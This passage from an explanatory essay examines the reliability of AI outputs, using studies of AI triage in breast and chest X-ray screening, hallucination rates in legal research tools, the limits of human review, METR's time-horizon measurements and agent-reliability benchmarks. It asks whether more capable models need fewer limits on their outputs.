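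The score is a weaker guide to the cancers that radiologists miss. In a later comparison of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for cancers found at screening to 93.5% but left the share for interval cancers almost unchanged. Under the MASAI rule, one radiologist instead of two would have read the mammograms for more than half of those interval cancers.

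Other programmes add AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each image, and images with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. This combination did better than conventional reading, but both radiologists still had to read every image.

### X-rays that look normal

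Some developers want software to report clearly normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) tested this on past images from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two specialists judged that 1,231 images showed something that mattered and 730 did not. The table gives the results at three thresholds. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

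| Abnormal images flagged | Normal images cleared | Abnormal images cleared | Share of all images cleared | Share of cleared images that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 | 12 | 18% | 3.4% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 | 25 | 21% | 6.1% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second clears 165 more normal images and misses 11 more abnormal ones. The next step clears only 41 more and misses another 13.

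The hospitals' radiology reports had missed 158 abnormal images. When the researchers set the software's threshold so that it missed the same number, 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), the study's lead author, Louis Plesner, says he thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's situation and the software does not. The software therefore has to miss fewer abnormalities than a radiologist does to be equally safe. It had no more critical misses than the reports once it flagged at least 95.4% of abnormal images.

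These figures compare the software with radiologists, not the combination with radiologists alone. If the software clears images at the 98% threshold and radiologists read the others exactly as before, the combination misses the 25 abnormal images that the software clears, plus any that radiologists miss among the rest. The total is between 158 and 183, depending on how many of the 25 the radiologists would have missed anyway. Automatic clearing therefore saves work but can't reduce misses unless radiologists use the saved time or the software's warnings to read the remaining images better. The Danish researchers say a test in routine practice has to come first.

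Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and consider the technology ready for clinical use. Their figures call for some caution:

- In a study of about a million images from India, the software cleared 99.8% of them. Only 0.1% of the cleared images were abnormal, but it had missed a third of all abnormal ones. The selective error was tiny because abnormalities were so rare.
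- A Russian study, also led by Vasilev, reports clearing 54.8% of 575,549 screening images without flagging a single normal one. About 45% of the people screened would then have had an abnormality, whereas the review puts the usual share between 1% and 20%.
- The review says that software cleared 28% of images in an earlier Danish study by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*. The counts in the review give 8.5%. The 28% is the share of normal images cleared.

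Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that British law still requires a person to sign every report, and that doctors have no standard definition of a normal X-ray, since an image that is normal for an elderly patient with lung disease may not be for a young one. A pilot in Singapore avoids both problems by changing only the order of work, so radiologists still report on every image. According to *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, a radiologist reports on "abnormal" images the same day, while the patient's own doctor can look at "normal" ones first and ask for an early report if unsure.

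Sorting images into normal and abnormal is a much narrower task than writing a full report. RSNA describes a comparison of four models that generate reports freely. Across the models, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations.

### Legal answers from a fixed library

Legal research tools instead restrict the documents from which a model may answer. The software first searches a legal database, then gives the model the documents it finds. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such products with 202 questions they had registered in advance. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it stated something false or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it did not address the question or lacked proper sources. The last two columns are calculated by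 treating incomplete answers as withheld.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 82% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 75% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 37% | 46% |

All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it answered without searching documents. Ask Practical Law AI has the narrowest library. It searches only articles by its publisher's lawyers, while the other two also search court decisions and statutes. It left most questions without a complete answer, and the answers it did give were no more trustworthy than Westlaw's. The products differ in other ways too, so the library may not explain all of the difference in their results.

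A model restricted to certain sources can still misstate them. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer has to read the cited case to catch such errors. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so they took longer to check.

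Magesh and colleagues tested the tools between March and May 2024, and these products have probably changed a great deal since. No lawyer corrected the tools' answers in the tests, so the results don't establish whether a lawyer does better with such a tool than without one.

### Rare errors

A lawyer soon learns to check an AI tool that makes a mistake in every third answer, but may check a much more accurate one less carefully. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites experiments in which people searching images missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. Naito also cites an economic analysis in which Bastani and Cachon conclude that employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate.

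Suppose a person checks 10,000 outputs. If 5% are wrong and the person catches 90% of the mistakes, 50 get through. Now suppose a better system gets only 1% wrong, but the person catches only 60% of the mistakes, so 40 get through. The system makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the number that get through falls by only a fifth. If the person caught just 40%, 60 mistakes would get through, more than with the worse system. Checking would still help, since 100 would get through without it, but the person would have to read 250 outputs for each mistake found.

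People can also accept a machine's wrong suggestion. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites a study in which radiologists raised more false alarms when the AI's result was wrong.

One response is to have people read fewer cases, chosen so that problems are more common among them. In a Korean screening study that Vasilev and colleagues include, 11% of 5,887 chest X-rays were abnormal. After the software cleared 2,526 of the X-rays, 19% of the rest were abnormal. The cleared X-rays included 18 abnormal ones, which no radiologist would have seen.

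### More cases than people can review

Sorting may not be enough if the number of cases keeps growing. Naito puts the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases that need review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. Once the left side exceeds C, reviewers must leave some cases unread or read each one less carefully. In American patent offices, according to research that Naito cites, examiners with fewer hours per application search less, grant more patents and grant less valid ones. Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests was a sudden version of the same problem.

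AI can raise V because it makes applications easy to write. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

A more accurate review does not necessarily compensate for this. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate. If it used to approve 40 harmful products out of 1,000 applications, it now approves 60 out of 3,000. The example leaves out that the agency also approves many more useful products. Naito replies that the absolute number of failures is what matters when mistakes do severe or irreversible harm. That standard is reasonable for some dangers, but for a drug that saves lives, the benefit of extra approvals should count too.

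When the workload grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how many cases each verified person may submit and making unusually long or complex submissions wait. In a simulation, these limits postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The simulation uses assumed figures instead of data, and the advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to get around the complexity score within about six years. Even with the limits, in the median run, half of the demand in year ten exceeds what reviewers can handle. The limits mainly protect the quality of each review by making applicants wait.

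Some institutions already limit how many submissions they take. In 2026, one large archive of research papers capped submissions at two per person per month. A court could hardly do the same, because people have a right to bring a case.

### Harder cases for the people who remain

Removing the easy cases saves less time than you might expect from their number. If 60 of 100 images take a radiologist one minute each and the other 40 take four, removing the 60 saves 27% of the time. It also makes the radiologist appear less accurate. Someone who gets 99% of the easy images and 89% of the hard ones right averages 95%, but will get only 89% right after the software takes the easy ones. A developer who uses the 95% figure to set the handover threshold will send the radiologist too many images.

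Nash and colleagues worry that a list of only difficult images could tire radiologists. They also suggest that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose confidence in calling one normal, and that trainees may never learn to. They propose more breaks and mixing some normal images back into the list, which would give up part of the time saved.

Leaving every image with the radiologist avoids these problems but may save almost no time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which AI support shortened the reading of each chest X-ray by 1.5 seconds. This saved 11 radiologists a combined total of about 7.8 hours over four months and 18,680 images.

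### Audits

A system's mistakes go unnoticed if nobody reads the cases it clears. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report on a random sample of the X-rays that AI has called normal. The sample must be large to show that errors are rare. If an audit of 299 cleared images finds no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 images without a mistake.

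Random audits test the system, and Naito suggests also testing the reviewers by inserting known mistakes into their work and reducing their daily load if they start to miss them. The planted mistakes would also make errors less rare, which might keep reviewers alert. Both proposals are sensible, but neither paper has results from trying them. An audit is also slow to reveal a sudden change, such as a new X-ray machine whose images the software misreads. An expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* says there is not yet a reliable way to detect such changes continuously.

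### Where the combination works

In MASAI and the more convincing X-ray studies, the software answered one narrow question, and a later diagnosis or a specialist could check the answer. The legal tools wrote open-ended answers, and lawyers had no reliable sign of which ones to doubt. The medical software also ranked its cases, so users could choose a threshold based on how much harm a missed disease would do.

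The number of patients limits the number of images in a screening programme, so better software does not bring in many new cases. For this reason, Naito excludes diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff from the overload argument. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every image. It is the only one of these studies that assigned people at random and compared the whole combination of software and radiologists with existing practice.

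## Do more capable models need fewer limits?

Limits on outputs are useful mainly because AI systems make mistakes. If newer models make far fewer, developers might need most of these limits for only a few more years. But people tend to give better models harder work, which could bring the error rate back up.

### Trading task length for reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the model six times on each and fits a curve to the results, which can be written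 as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8. METR's estimates for two Anthropic models are:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's older task set | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
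| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 16 h or more | 3 h 06 min | 5.2 or more |

The ratio measures how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them more reliably. For Opus 4.5 to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, its tasks must be about a tenth as long.

The table also shows that the employer can use a better model to reduce failures or to assign longer tasks. Suppose a company limits Opus 4.5 to 27-minute tasks and then switches to Mythos Preview, which has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. If it keeps the limit, the failure rate falls from 20% to about 5%, based on the curve for Mythos Preview. If it raises the limit to three hours, the model can do much longer tasks at the same 20% failure rate.

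Giving a model shorter tasks improves its reliability less than it would if errors simply compounded over time. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time (its 50% horizon) would be only 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The measured ratios are larger, which suggests that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, support this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

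A company could therefore gain more by choosing suitable tasks than by shortening them all, if it can tell in advance which are suitable. Six runs are a weak test of any one task, because a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six.

### METR's warnings

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the 50% horizon for Mythos Preview is little more than a lower limit. The two models' results also come from different task sets. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its larger set, the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, but those margins are too wide for exact comparisons.

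METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks or a different method could change the result considerably. Extending the curves to 99% gives numbers that are not a sensible basis for a limit. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon would be about 7 seconds. For Mythos Preview, it would be about 4 minutes if the 50% horizon is 16 hours, but less than 2 minutes if it is 24 hours. This is because the 80% horizon is fixed, so a longer 50% horizon makes the curve flatter and the 99% horizon shorter.

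The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. The human times come from skilled people who did not know the project, so an employee familiar with it would often be faster.

Horizons also differ between subjects. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, partly with less robust data. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other areas but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. An 80% horizon of three hours in programming is therefore weak evidence of a model's horizon for handling insurance claims unaided.

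### Accuracy rose faster than other measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They used twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness: how much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rephrases the request.
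- Predictability: whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breaches are.

The overall score is the average of the first three groups. It excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. The researchers ran each task five times, had another model write five paraphrases of each request, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

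The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google allows a closer comparison of two generations of one model:

| Measure | GAIA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Airline desk: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Airline desk: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
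|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| Overall reliability | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Accuracy kept after rephrasing | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Gemini's failures on GAIA fell by half, from 47.5% to 23.8% of attempts, while its reliability score rose by only 0.04. If reliability means how rarely a system's outputs are wrong, Gemini became much more reliable. The score improved less because Rabanser and colleagues designed it to measure what kind of failures a model has, rather than how many. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent with 25.7% accuracy and the same reliability score as Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.82. An agent that fails the same tasks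 every time counts as consistent, and if it also reports low confidence, it counts as predictable.

This helps reconcile the study with METR's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, estimated that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's abstract attributes this growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A model can make fewer fatal mistakes without becoming much better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

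The first version of the Princeton study also made agents look less consistent than they were. An error in the formula gave any task with mixed results a score of 0 for outcome consistency, even if the agent succeeded in four out of five attempts. The corrected formula gives a task with four successes in five attempts a score of 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could access the answers to some GAIA tasks, for example through online copies of the benchmark, and blocked that access. After making these corrections and adding newer models, they still found that accuracy had improved much faster than reliability.

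### Better models and the cost of abstaining

The AUROC row, which shows how well a model's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones, matters most for rules that withhold doubtful outputs. Gemini's AUROC fell slightly on GAIA and clearly on the airline desk, though the airline test has only 26 tasks. Across all the models, AUROC generally improved on the airline desk but not on GAIA.

Higher accuracy can still make up for a weaker ranking. By the earlier formula, the area under the curve of wrong answers released on GAIA is 0.175 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.079 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the airline desk, the area falls from 0.107 to 0.079. Averaged over all thresholds, the newer model therefore releases fewer wrong answers on both tests.

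Abstaining can nevertheless become more wasteful as a model improves. Suppose a rule withholds half of a model's wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones. The table shows the effect on 1,000 questions.

| Accuracy without the rule | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Right answers lost per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 75% | 125 | 150 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 25 | 190 | 7.6 |

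If a mistake loses three times as many points as a right answer gains, the rule is worthwhile for the first two models but not for the third, so the developer should loosen it for the third. Unlike a fixed rule, such as sending every fifth case to a person, a threshold based on accurate probabilities adjusts by itself, because fewer of the better model's answers fall below it.

### Larger models and "I don't know"

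An older result suggested that larger models might need more restrictions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that larger models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Wrong answers can increase even as accuracy rises. For example, a small model might answer 50 of 100 questions and get 30 right, while a larger one answers 95 and gets 55 right. The larger model gives 25 more right answers, but it also makes 40 mistakes instead of 20.

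Since then, some developers have taught capable models to abstain much more often. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions in SimpleQA, and Gemini 4 Carbon combines high accuracy with few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. The 2024 finding is therefore better explained by how developers trained those models than by their size. But frequent abstention was still unusual in late 2025. Of the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested, one attempted 42% of the questions and the rest attempted at least 65%.

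Jackson and colleagues also compared models with published parameter counts. Larger models clearly tended to answer more questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were not consistently lower. Size alone did not predict the net score (right answers minus wrong ones). Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size.

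The net score can fall as knowledge increases because it equals

a − h(1 − a)

where a is accuracy and h is the hallucination rate. If accuracy doubles from 20% to 40% but the hallucination rate rises from 30% to 80%, the net score falls from −4 to −8. Two of the largest companies' models showed a similar difference at equal accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but their hallucination rates of 64% and 81% mean that Grok 4 got about 39% wrong and GPT-5 about 49%.

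### Fewer mistakes or harder work?

The case for removing limits as models improve is strong when the task stays the same. If a company only needs 27-minute programming jobs, all of the improvement can go toward reducing failures. Format restrictions may also reduce accuracy less in better models, since the largest losses appeared mostly in small models.

Developers often use more capable models to attempt more. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey and interview study, found that reliability was still the main obstacle to developing agents. Teams still deployed agents by strictly limiting their environments and how much they could do alone. Failures became more common as tasks became more complex, especially when an agent had to combine different kinds of data, and teams often responded by having people check the results. The interviews show why limits remain in use, but they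 do not follow the same teams over time, so they cannot show that error rates return to the same level after each new model.

Models also need to meet a higher standard when they work more independently. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone and its failures are unpredictable. If a company removes the reviewer because the model has improved, more mistakes may reach customers even though the model makes fewer.

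In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents acting alone in high-stakes work must be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this. A straight-line projection of their reliability score would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. If the failure rate halved every year, for instance, it would take nearly seven years to fall from 10% to 0.1%, and more than thirteen to fall from 10% to 0.001%.

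METR's figures suggest faster progress on some work. METR estimates that Opus 4.5 fails 20% of 27-minute tasks and Mythos Preview about 5%, and it added the two models to its results less than five months apart. But this comparison relies on tidy tasks, two task sets and a fitted curve, so it is weak evidence that agents will soon succeed 99.9% of the time on ordinary work.

Some limits become stricter because models improve. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, so a filter against dangerous requests has more harm to prevent. This is why Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. Such a filter would still be needed if the model made fewer accidental mistakes.
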